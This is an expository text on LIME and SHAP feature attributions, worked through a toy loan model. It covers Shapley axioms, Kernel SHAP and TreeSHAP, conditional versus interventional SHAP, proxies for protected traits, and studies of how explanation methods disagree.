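| A only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.225 |

The first row shows an applicant what she gained by having a steady job and a long record of repayment, while the last shows the bank why she scored so far above its usual customer. In a real population, people with steady incomes also tend to have longer credit histories, which raises a further question about how to fill in an absent feature.

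An all-zero baseline can be arbitrary, because what zero means depends on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with a feature for gender. In the explanation of a man's prediction, being male gets a share of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. The loan model has the same problem. If the lender recorded "short credit history" instead of "long credit history", the all-zero baseline would be a person with a long credit history. The applicant would match that person on credit history, so A would get the entire 0.80.

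In the gender example, using the average person as the baseline removes the dependence on how gender is coded, but it compares the man with somebody who is half male and half female. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point. A single baseline does save compute, because it needs only one run of the model per group of features.

### Three properties and a theorem

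An additive explanation is a constant plus one number for each feature present. Lundberg and Lee justify using Shapley values with three properties that they think any such explanation should have.

Local accuracy means the constant and the shares add up to the model's actual output. LIME's surrogate lacks this property. With equal weights, it gave the loan applicant 0.75 instead of the model's 0.90.

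Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a share of 0. For example, a word that doesn't occur in a message can't receive credit for the prediction. Home ownership (C) gets 0 for a different reason. The applicant owns a home, so the feature isn't missing, but adding it never changes the score, whichever features were added before it.

Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every combination with other features, the feature's share does not fall. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show that Ando Saabas's method, then in use for decision trees, violates this requirement. The method follows a case down the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its split. In their example, a tree gives a disease risk of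 80 to people with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, the expected risk is 20. For a person with both, it rises to 40 after the split on fever and to 80 after the split on cough, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40.

A second tree adds 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough. Cough now matters more, so the tree splits on it first. The expected risk rises from 25 to 50 after the cough split and to 90 after the fever split, which gives cough 25 and fever 40. The new split order lowers cough's score from 40 to 25, even though its influence increased. The Shapley value averages over both orders, giving fever and cough 30 each for the first tree, and fever 30 and cough 35 for the second.

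Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the meaning of a feature's absence is fixed, exactly one additive explanation has all three properties, and its scores are the Shapley values. Their proof rests on an earlier result in economics. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole total among the players, treats them symmetrically, and never reduces a player's share when all of that player's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Under such a rule, a player's share can depend only on those contributions, so a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Young then breaks any game into simple games in which some group earns (or loses) a fixed amount only if all its members are present. By symmetry, the members of such a group get equal amounts, as A and B did with the 0.60.

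Lundberg and Lee omit symmetry from their list as redundant, but the three properties as they word them do not imply it. For example, a rule that always adds features in alphabetical order gives A 0.20, B 0.60 and C nothing. The total is right, and the rule is consistent because each share is one of the feature's own marginal contributions. Symmetry excludes this rule by requiring that a feature's name or place in the table make no difference. Most people would accept that requirement, but it is an additional assumption.

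### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem specifies how to divide v, but not which v to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list various ways of applying Shapley values to models, which differ in how they use the model, the training data and the baseline. Each method is the unique solution for its own game, yet different methods can divide the same prediction very differently. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless as a reason to prefer one method. They favour an explicit baseline input and prove a separate uniqueness theorem for that version. Their criticism seems right, though an explicit baseline only makes the choice visible and doesn't determine which baseline to use.

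The user also chooses which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compare explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability) and the yes/no decision based on that probability. They find that these explanations can differ in which feature is most important and even in the sign of a feature's share.

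In the loan model, credit history (B) has a 0.30 share of the score, but its share can change if the payout is the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Suppose the baseline is all zeros. If the lender approves every score above 0.25, a steady income (A) is enough by itself, so A gets a share of 1 and B gets 0. If the cut-off is 0.50, approval requires both, and each gets 0.50.

The theorem also doesn't show that a sum of separate shares describes the model well, because it covers only explanations of that form. Suppose another lender uses the model 0.10 + 0.50A + 0.30B. For the same applicant and the all-zero baseline, SHAP again gives shares of 0.50 and 0.30, so the shares can't distinguish this model from the original lender's. But if the applicant loses her steady income, her score falls to 0.40 under this model and to 0.10 under the original.

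Lundberg, Erion and Lee offer SHAP interaction values as a partial remedy. For a pair of features, these measure how much more the two add together than they add separately, averaged over the combinations of the other features. Each feature in the pair receives half of this value, and the rest of a feature's share is its main effect. For the loan applicant, the interaction of A and B is 0.60, or 0.30 each. The main effects are 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for A and 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 for B. The interaction value and main effects match the loan model's coefficients exactly, and they distinguish it from the other lender's model, whose interaction value is 0. However, the explanation is longer, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and interactions among three or more features are folded into the pair values rather than shown separately.

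### Comparisons with human judgement

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP divides credit as people do. They argued that a good explanation of a simple model should agree with one given by a person who understands the model. They gave two small problems to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and compared their answers with those of SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks.

Thirty people saw a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. They divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. A symptom adds 5 to the score if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so SHAP gives each symptom the average, which is 1.

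In the other problem, 52 people read about three men whose joint winnings depended on the best score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they won $5. SHAP gives them $3, $2 and nothing. In both problems, Lundberg and Lee found that the most common human answer agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the other methods.

Two later studies support the same conclusion. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 people the first fever and cough tree, told them that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points. An equal split was the most common answer. A smaller group gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), 33 people divided credit in twelve cases based on four simple models, and all the methods based on Shapley values matched the participants' consensus.

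These studies are small, and their models have two or three easily understood inputs. They support the claim that people find the Shapley division natural, but people can find an explanation plausible without being able to use it correctly. In the sickness problem, curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, even though both symptoms get +1, which suggests that curing the cough would lower the score.

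The studies also don't show which baseline to choose, because the people who divided the 60 points already knew that the comparison was with a risk of 20. Every Shapley method in the 2019 study passed, so that study gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Kernel SHAP

The formula requires the value of every group of features. Three features form 8 groups, but 30 form more than a billion, and each group needs at least one run of the model. Most software therefore estimates the shares.

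Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP itself, is LIME with different settings. It drops LIME's penalty for complexity and replaces the distance-based weights with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

M is the number of features, |z′| is the number still present in the altered copy, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of different copies with that many features present. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear surrogate fitted to all copies with these weights has the Shapley values as its coefficients.

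The formula divides by zero for the copy with every feature and the copy with none, so it gives both an infinite weight. Sarpong and Commey explain that Kernel SHAP handles these two copies as strict conditions, requiring the surrogate to return the baseline's output when no features are present and the actual prediction when all are.

For the loan model, each of the other six copies has a weight of 1/3. The best fit that meets the two conditions is 0.10 + 0.50A + 0.30B, which gives the same shares as before. LIME with equal weights gave the same two numbers, but only because the loan model has no interaction of more than two features. For a model that multiplies three yes/no features, LIME with equal weights gives each feature 1/4, while SHAP gives each 1/3.

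SHAP's kernel gives the most weight to copies that have lost very few features or nearly all of them. With 15 features, a copy that has lost one feature and a copy that has only one left each weigh 1,716 times as much as a copy that has lost about half. LIME's kernel would give the copy with one feature left almost the lowest weight of all. SHAP's explanations are therefore local in that they concern one prediction, but they also depend on how the model behaves far from that input.

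In practice Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the copies, so its results, like LIME's, vary from run to run. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of its 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP needed fewer evaluations of the model than the older sampling method to reach a given accuracy. LIME's scores could settle far from the Shapley values.

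### Faster methods for particular models

For some models nobody needs to sample. If a model is linear and its features are independent, a feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average:

φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

TreeSHAP, by Lundberg, Erion and Lee, computes exact SHAP values for decision trees and for models that add up many trees. When a tree splits on a feature that is present, TreeSHAP follows the branch the case would take. When the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by the proportion of training cases that went that way. TreeSHAP therefore gets its baseline from the training-case counts stored in the tree.

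Doing this separately for every group of features would take as long as the general formula. TreeSHAP handles all groups in a single pass down the tree, tracking what proportion of the groups of each size reaches each leaf, because the Shapley weights depend on group size. This reduces the running time from order T·L·2^M to order T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in a tree, M is the number of features and D is the depth of the deepest tree. With 100 features and trees of depth 10, 2^M is about 10^30 and D² is 100. A model of that size with 1,000 trees took 0.08 seconds per explanation.

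*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) speeds this up by replacing the bookkeeping with a formula evaluated at a small, fixed number of points. On 12 benchmarks for XGBoost, a popular library for models made of many trees, it was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast on ordinary processors, and 3.80 to 58.11 times as fast for pairwise interactions. XGBoost already uses it on graphics processors. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) presents a similar method that was faster than Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 timing tests on graphics processors.

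### Better estimates for black boxes

When software can see only a model's inputs and outputs, progress has to come from using each run of the model better. A common trick is paired sampling, in which every sampled group of features comes with its complement, the group of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why it works. They split v into an even part, which is the same for a group and its complement, and an odd part, which has the opposite sign for the complement:

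v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ] / 2

The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value. Paired sampling separates it from the odd part, so variation in the even part no longer distorts the estimated Shapley values.

Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part. It uses a model made of many trees to find the most important interactions, then fits a regression that includes them. Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with ten other estimators on eight prediction tasks with 14 to 101 features, allowing about 100 runs of the model per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.50. RegressionMSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), came second with 2.62. It also fits trees to the sampled results, then corrects for the trees' errors. LeverageSHAP, an improved form of Kernel SHAP, had an average rank of 3.25. On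 a health survey with 79 features, OddSHAP's mean squared error was about a tenth of LeverageSHAP's. RegressionMSR was more accurate than OddSHAP on both the language model and the image model, though.

All of these methods decide which groups to try without regard to the particular features in them. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses the groups as it runs. It maintains a statistical estimate of v, along with its uncertainty, and next tries the pair of complementary groups expected to give the most information about the Shapley values. An earlier version of the idea could take hours or days to make these choices, and ShapleyOG cut that time by a factor of up to 1,634. For the same total time, its average error is lower than that of the fixed schemes when a single run of the model takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs are enough. For faster models,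 it is better to spend the time on more runs than on choosing groups.

Better estimators reduce the error in the shares for a given v. They don't make the choice of v any easier.

### Reading the plots

Most users first encounter SHAP through its plots. The loan model has only four kinds of applicant. For each kind, the table gives every feature's share of the prediction, measured from the population average of 0.35, and home ownership's share is always 0.

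| Applicant has | Score | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income and long credit history | 0.90 | +0.325 | +0.225 |
| Steady income only | 0.30 | +0.175 | −0.225 |
| Long credit history only | 0.10 | −0.325 | +0.075 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −0.175 | −0.075 |

A negative share applies to the applicant's actual value, even when that value is "no". The third applicant's lack of a steady income accounts for −0.325. Her long credit history gets +0.075, even though her score would stay at 0.10 without it, because the average also includes comparisons in which she has a steady income.

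A waterfall plot shows one row of this table. It starts at the bottom with the base value, here 0.35, and each bar moves the total up or down by one feature's share until it reaches the prediction at the top. Red bars are positive and blue bars are negative. The grey text beside a feature's name is its value for this person, not its share. According to the SHAP manual, the plot sorts features by the size of their shares and groups the smallest at the bottom if there are too many to show. For the first applicant, the total stays at 0.35 after home ownership, rises to 0.575 with credit history, and reaches 0.90 with income. The 0.575 is only a running total, not the average score of applicants with a long credit history, which is 0.50.

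A force plot shows the same shares end to end along a single line, with the positive ones pushing against the negative ones.

For XGBoost classifiers, SHAP by default explains log-odds rather than probabilities. A SHAP value of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73% but one of 95% only to 98%, so the same value can mean a large change in probability for one person and a small one for another.

SHAP's waterfall plot documentation uses a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In one explanation, a capital gain of $2,174 greatly reduces the predicted probability, which seems odd because capital gains are income. A plot of the whole dataset shows that a small gain leads to a lower prediction than no gain. The waterfall plot could not have shown this because it explains the prediction for only one person.

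A summary plot, often called a beeswarm plot, shows every person's shares at once. Each feature has a row with one dot per person, and the dot's horizontal position is the feature's share for that person. Dots pile up where many people have similar shares. Unlike in a waterfall plot, blue means that the person has a low value of the feature, and red means a high one. In the loan model, the row for income would have red dots at 0.325 and 0.175 and blue dots at −0.175 and −0.325.

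Lundberg, Erion and Lee drew such a plot for a model of mortality trained on 9,932 people whom a US health survey had followed for up to 20 years. Age was the most important feature. Systolic blood pressure contributed little to the prediction for most people but a lot for a minority with high blood pressure. A single figure for its importance would have hidden this difference.

A SHAP bar chart shows that single figure for each feature. It is usually the average absolute value of the feature's shares, which for the loan model is 0.25 for income and 0.15 for credit history. Absolute values are needed because, with this baseline, each feature's signed shares average to zero over the population.

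A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its share on the vertical axis. If people with the same value have different shares, the feature interacts with others. For applicants with a steady income, for example, the share for income is either 0.325 or 0.175, depending on their credit history. Colouring the dots by a second feature can show whether the two interact. In the mortality model, colouring by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

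## A loan model with correlated features

In the SHAP calculations so far, steady income and credit history were independent, and home ownership played no part. Real features tend to be correlated. Suppose everyone in the lender's population who has a long credit history (B) also owns a home (C), and nobody else does. Steady income (A) is still independent of both. The population then contains four equally common kinds of people: those with all three features, those with only a steady income, those with only a long credit history and a home, and those with none.

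"Removing" the applicant's credit history can now mean two things. The software can change that one entry and leave her a homeowner, but no applicant with that combination exists. Or it can treat the entry as unknown, but her home ownership still reveals it. SHAP has a version for each meaning, and the two versions explain the same prediction differently.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

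v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. To compute it, interventional SHAP takes the other features' values from the whole population, while conditional SHAP takes them only from people who match the applicant on the features in S.

Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's values of the features in S, X_R for the remaining features, and the vertical bar restricts the average to people who share those values.

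In the group of A and C, the applicant has a steady income and a home, and the software must fill in her credit history. Interventional SHAP fills it in from the whole population, half of which has a long credit history, so it averages 0.90 and 0.30 and gets 0.60. But conditional SHAP uses only applicants who also have a steady income and a home. Every homeowner has a long credit history, so it gets 0.90.

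| Features known | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The columns differ in only two rows, but this is enough to change every share.

| Version | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
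| Interventional | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the conditional version, B adds 0.15 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.30 in the order A, B, C, and nothing in the three orders where it comes after C. Its average is 0.10, and C's is the same because B and C are interchangeable. A adds 0.25 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.40 in the other four, so its average is 0.35. The shares in both rows sum to 0.55, as required.

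Conditional SHAP has therefore credited a feature that the formula does not contain. This also happens with real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a linear model that predicts whether people will die within five years, based on a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gives body mass index a share of the credit because it is correlated with the other features, whose shares become relatively smaller.

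### Applicants who cannot exist

Interventional SHAP has the opposite fault. For the group of A and B, it keeps the applicant's long credit history and draws her home ownership from the whole population. Half of its queries then describe someone with a long credit history and no home. The same happens for B alone, C alone, and A with C.

These queries are harmless here because the formula ignores C, but a model trained on this population might use C. B and C never differ in the training data, so the data doesn't determine which of them the model should use, or what it should do when they differ. The four models below give every real person the same score, but interventional SHAP explains the applicant's score differently for each model.

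| Model | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.60AB | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.60AC | 0.325 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.60ABC | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| The first model, but with a score of 0 for anyone who has A and B without C | 0.2875 | 0.075 | 0.1875 |

In the last row, a rule that applies to nobody makes home ownership count for more than twice as much as credit history. Conditional SHAP gives 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10 for all four models. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that conditional SHAP gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs.

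They also measured how often impossible inputs lead to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features that normally all agree, apart from some noise. In 1% of the cases, the first five features disagreed with the rest, and a model learned to flag these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest shares. Interventional SHAP failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed much less often. Interventional SHAP combines values from different cases, which produces features that disagree, so it was comparing each real outlier with outliers it had created.

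In some datasets, impossible inputs are almost unavoidable. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is the product of the first two. If only one input is changed, the third almost always stops being equal to that product.

LIME has the same problem because its usual sampling ignores the dependence between features, as Amoukou and Brunel point out. Of the eight possible copies of the loan applicant, four have a home or a long credit history but not both. A narrower kernel makes this worse because it gives more weight to the copies closest to the applicant. The three closest each lack one feature, and only the one without a steady income could be a real person.

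### The dispute over the right version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the entries typed into the computer. The entries cause the output, and anyone can set one entry without changing the others. If a programmer fixes the entries in S and lets the rest vary as they usually do, the average output is the interventional v(S). Conditional SHAP mixes this effect with what one can infer about the rest from the entries in S. In their simplest example, a model returns its first feature and ignores the second, which always equals the first, yet conditional SHAP gives each feature half the credit.

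This argument works well for the loan applicant. If the lender deletes her home from the form, her score stays at 0.90, so a share of 0 for home ownership is right and 0.10 is misleading. But the guarantee covers only features that the model ignores everywhere. Amoukou and Brunel's model switches between two pairs of features, and SHAP generally gives a share even to the pair not in use, because it also averages over cases where the model does use that pair. This happens even when all the features are independent and the two versions of SHAP give the same result.

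Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue instead that v(S) should be the best guess of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S and uses everything those features reveal. Someone who knows only that the loan applicant owns a home should expect a score of 0.50, so by this standard the interventional value of 0.35 is a poor estimate. In one simulation with ten dependent features, Kernel SHAP had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for the best of their new methods.

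The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, then sorted the features into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most according to their conditional method lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

Simulations cannot settle this dispute, because each side measures error against its own definition. Aas and colleagues treat the conditional values as the true ones. In their tests with linear models, Janzing and colleagues took a feature's true share to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. That is the interventional share of a linear model, so the interventional version was bound to do better.

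*True to the Model or True to the Data?* proposes that the right version depends on the purpose. One of its tests uses a model of loan defaults trained on data from LendingClub, a lending website. The test ranks each applicant's features by their shares and resets up to ten of them to the population average, one after another. The predicted risk falls much further with the interventional ranking. The test is also nearly circular, since for such a model the interventional share is the effect of resetting that feature. But it confirms that the interventional version identifies the features that change the output.

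The other test starts with real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulates a response to a drug that depends on 40 of them. The model is a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP finds more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it spreads credit to genes that the model dropped. Interventional SHAP gives a similar result when the model itself spreads weight over similar genes. Training such a model took seconds, while the preparatory calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours.

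Frye and colleagues found evidence for the same interpretation of the conditional version. They trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible groups of those drugs and measured how much accuracy each drug added. These gains matched the original model's conditional shares, averaged over the dataset. So for an accurate model, conditional shares show which facts help to predict the outcome, whether or not the model uses them.

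Kumar and colleagues object to interventional SHAP because of the impossible inputs, and to conditional SHAP because someone must decide which features count as players. In the loan model, if the lender leaves home ownership (C) off the list, conditional SHAP gives A 0.325 and B 0.225. If the lender includes it, A gets 0.35, and B and C together get 0.20, even though the model and the applicant are the same and home ownership adds no information beyond what credit history contains. Conditional SHAP also requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another for every possible group, and errors in those estimates become errors in the shares.

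The compromise seems right about the difference in purpose, but it does not resolve these objections. The shares still depend on applicants who could not exist if the user wants to be true to the model, and on which features are listed if the user wants to be true to the data.

Treating B and C as a single feature avoids this problem in the loan model. The two then enter and leave together, so no query concerns an impossible person. Both versions give 0.325 to income and 0.225 to the pair for all four models in the table above. The explanation no longer distinguishes credit history from home ownership, but they could not be distinguished from the data either. Aas and colleagues suggest something similar, though they compute separate shares first and then add them, which would give the pair 0.20. Real features seldom coincide exactly, so somebody has to decide how closely related features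 must be to form a group.

### What the software computes

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. But Kernel SHAP fills in absent features from the whole dataset, which they justified by assuming that the features are independent. Kumar and colleagues explain that Kernel SHAP therefore computes the interventional version instead of the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues think that the interventional version, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation, is the right method.

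TreeSHAP has changed more. Its developers meant the original algorithm to take some account of dependence by using stored training-case counts, but it does not compute conditional SHAP values. In the simulation with ten features, Aas and colleagues found that its error was almost the same as Kernel SHAP's. The algorithm gives no credit to features a tree never splits on, because the tree contains no information about them. For a tree that computes the loan score from A and B, it gives 0.325, 0.225 and 0, the same as interventional SHAP. When the features in a tree depend on one another, the algorithm's results generally match neither conditional nor interventional SHAP.

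Janzing and colleagues report that the developers of the SHAP package had changed its tree software in line with their argument by November 2019. An older copy of the SHAP documentation lists the interventional version as the default, with the original method used when no background data is supplied. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes the same behaviour. Since version 0.47, dated March 2025 in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the default has been a setting called "auto", which follows the same rule. The SHAP documentation recommends a background sample of 100 to 1,000 cases.

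Two analysts can therefore explain the same tree model with the default settings and get different shares if only one supplies a dataset. Neither result is conditional SHAP, which requires other software, such as the shapr package by Aas and colleagues.

### Protected traits and their proxies

A proxy is a feature that can stand in for another because the two are correlated. Suppose C now means membership of the ethnic majority instead of home ownership, and still coincides with a long credit history. Credit history is then a proxy for ethnicity. The lender's formula does not contain C, so interventional SHAP gives ethnicity a share of 0, yet the average score is 0.50 in the majority and 0.20 among everyone else. The 0 is correct for the formula, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the two groups fare equally well.

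A lender could also produce that 0 on purpose. In the model that uses C directly, ethnicity has an interventional share of 0.225. Replacing C with B in the formula would reduce that share to 0 without changing anybody's score. Frye and colleagues did nearly the same thing with US census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases. The interventional share of sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero, but the two networks had similar conditional shares.

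Kumar and colleagues describe a more aggressive trick that other researchers demonstrated against Kernel SHAP. The model discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP generates. Because those inputs influence the shares, the explanation makes the model look fair.

Conditional SHAP is better at detecting proxies, since it gives ethnicity 0.10 whether the formula contains B or C. For the same reason, it can't show which of the two the lender uses. The share is also hard to interpret because it depends on which columns are included. If an auditor lists only income and ethnicity as players, ethnicity gets 0.225. If the data contain one more column that coincides with B and C, ethnicity's share drops to about 0.06. A lender with many overlapping columns could report a small share for ethnicity while the gap between the groups stayed the same.

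Comparing the groups' average scores is simpler and reveals the gap of 0.30 without any attribution method. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* acknowledges that ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies. Interventional SHAP can then help show which entries produce the gap, if the model behaves sensibly on impossible inputs. All of these checks require data on the protected trait, which a lender may not have collected.

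### Effects in the world

These "interventional" shares are calculated by changing the values entered into the model. Janzing and colleagues explicitly rule out reading them as the effect of intervening in an applicant's life, and they make no claim about how a person's real features affect one another.

The difference is large for home ownership. Banks may give mortgages only to people with long credit histories, or people may acquire long credit histories by paying off mortgages. Either process could produce the same population, and the lender would train the same model on it. Suppose a person with a steady income, a short credit history and no home has a score of 0.30. In the first case, buying a home with inherited money would leave the score at 0.30. In the second, buying one with a mortgage would eventually raise it to 0.90. Each version of SHAP gives the same explanation in both cases,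 so one can't tell from home ownership's share, whether it is 0 or 0.10, if buying a home would raise the score.

These are effects on the score, not on repayment. Conditional SHAP's success with the leukaemia data does not show that it can find real-world causes either. It assigned credit to genes that predict the drug response, and in that simulation the true causes were among the best predictors. It also spreads credit to genes that merely correlate with a cause, just as it assigns 0.10 to home ownership.

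Asymmetric Shapley values, a proposal that Kumar and colleagues discuss, add outside causal knowledge by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If credit history leads to home ownership, three of the six orders remain, and the conditional version gives A 0.35, B 0.20 and C 0. If home ownership leads to credit history, B gets 0 and C gets 0.20. The user has to know the direction in advance, because the calculation still produces values when the direction is wrong. Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

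## LIME and SHAP compared on the same predictions

An applicant with a steady income but a short credit history scores 0.30 in the loan model 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.60AB. Suppose again that the three features are independent and that each is present in half of the lender's population. The table shows how LIME, with its default kernel width, and SHAP, with the population as its baseline, explain her score. The numbers are exact because the calculations include all eight possible applicants.

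| Method | Steady income | Short credit history | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.46 | −0.34 | 0 |
| SHAP | +0.175 | −0.225 | 0 |

According to LIME, her income matters most. According to SHAP, her credit history does.

The difference comes from the AB term. Her steady income adds 0.20 to the prediction with a short credit history but would add 0.80 with a long one. Her short credit history lowers the prediction by 0.60 with a steady income but would have no effect without one. By default, LIME weights a feature's effect in her actual situation at 57% and its effect in the other situation at 43%. SHAP weights them at 75% and 25%, then halves the result because half the population has the same value as she does. If the kernel width is below about 0.85, LIME also ranks credit history first.

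### How often explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how common such conflicts are. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. Nearly all thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

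The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The last column applies them to the applicant above, using her top two features for the first four measures and all three for the last two.

| Measure | Definition | LIME and SHAP for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Fraction of the top features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Fraction that both lists contain in the same position | 0 |
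| Sign agreement | Fraction that both lists contain with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Fraction with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Fraction of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.67 |

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME and Kernel SHAP with four methods based on the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. They used four datasets:

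- COMPAS, with seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom the models sorted into low and high risk of reoffending
- German Credit, with 20 features of 1,000 loan applicants
- AG News, with 127,600 sentences from news articles, sorted by topic
- ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects

They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model on each of the first two datasets. They used one neural network for the news and another for the photographs.

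The methods often disagreed. For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit, which has more features, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

On the news sentences, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same position in both lists. That measure is strict, since one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word down. But the rank correlations were also low, averaging 0.27 between LIME and the other methods and 0.11 between Kernel SHAP and the other methods.

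LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more on photographs. They shared 95% of the top image patches and gave 85% the same rank, with a rank correlation of 0.90. How often LIME and SHAP disagree therefore depends heavily on the data.

### How practitioners chose

Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so it is unsurprising that 68% of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree".

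Participants who saw a disagreement could choose either explanation or answer "it depends". They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the least popular method, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, in 7.0%.

Participants mostly gave weak reasons for choosing one explanation over another. In 33% of cases, they cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was. In 32%, they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, which makes it plausible but doesn't make it faithful to the model. In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

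Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to decide. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

### Different questions

Sampling error can't explain most of these disagreements, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. They cite later research showing that such methods all approximate the model with a linear one, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, LIME and Kernel SHAP differ mainly in how they weight the altered copies and in LIME's division of numerical features into bins.

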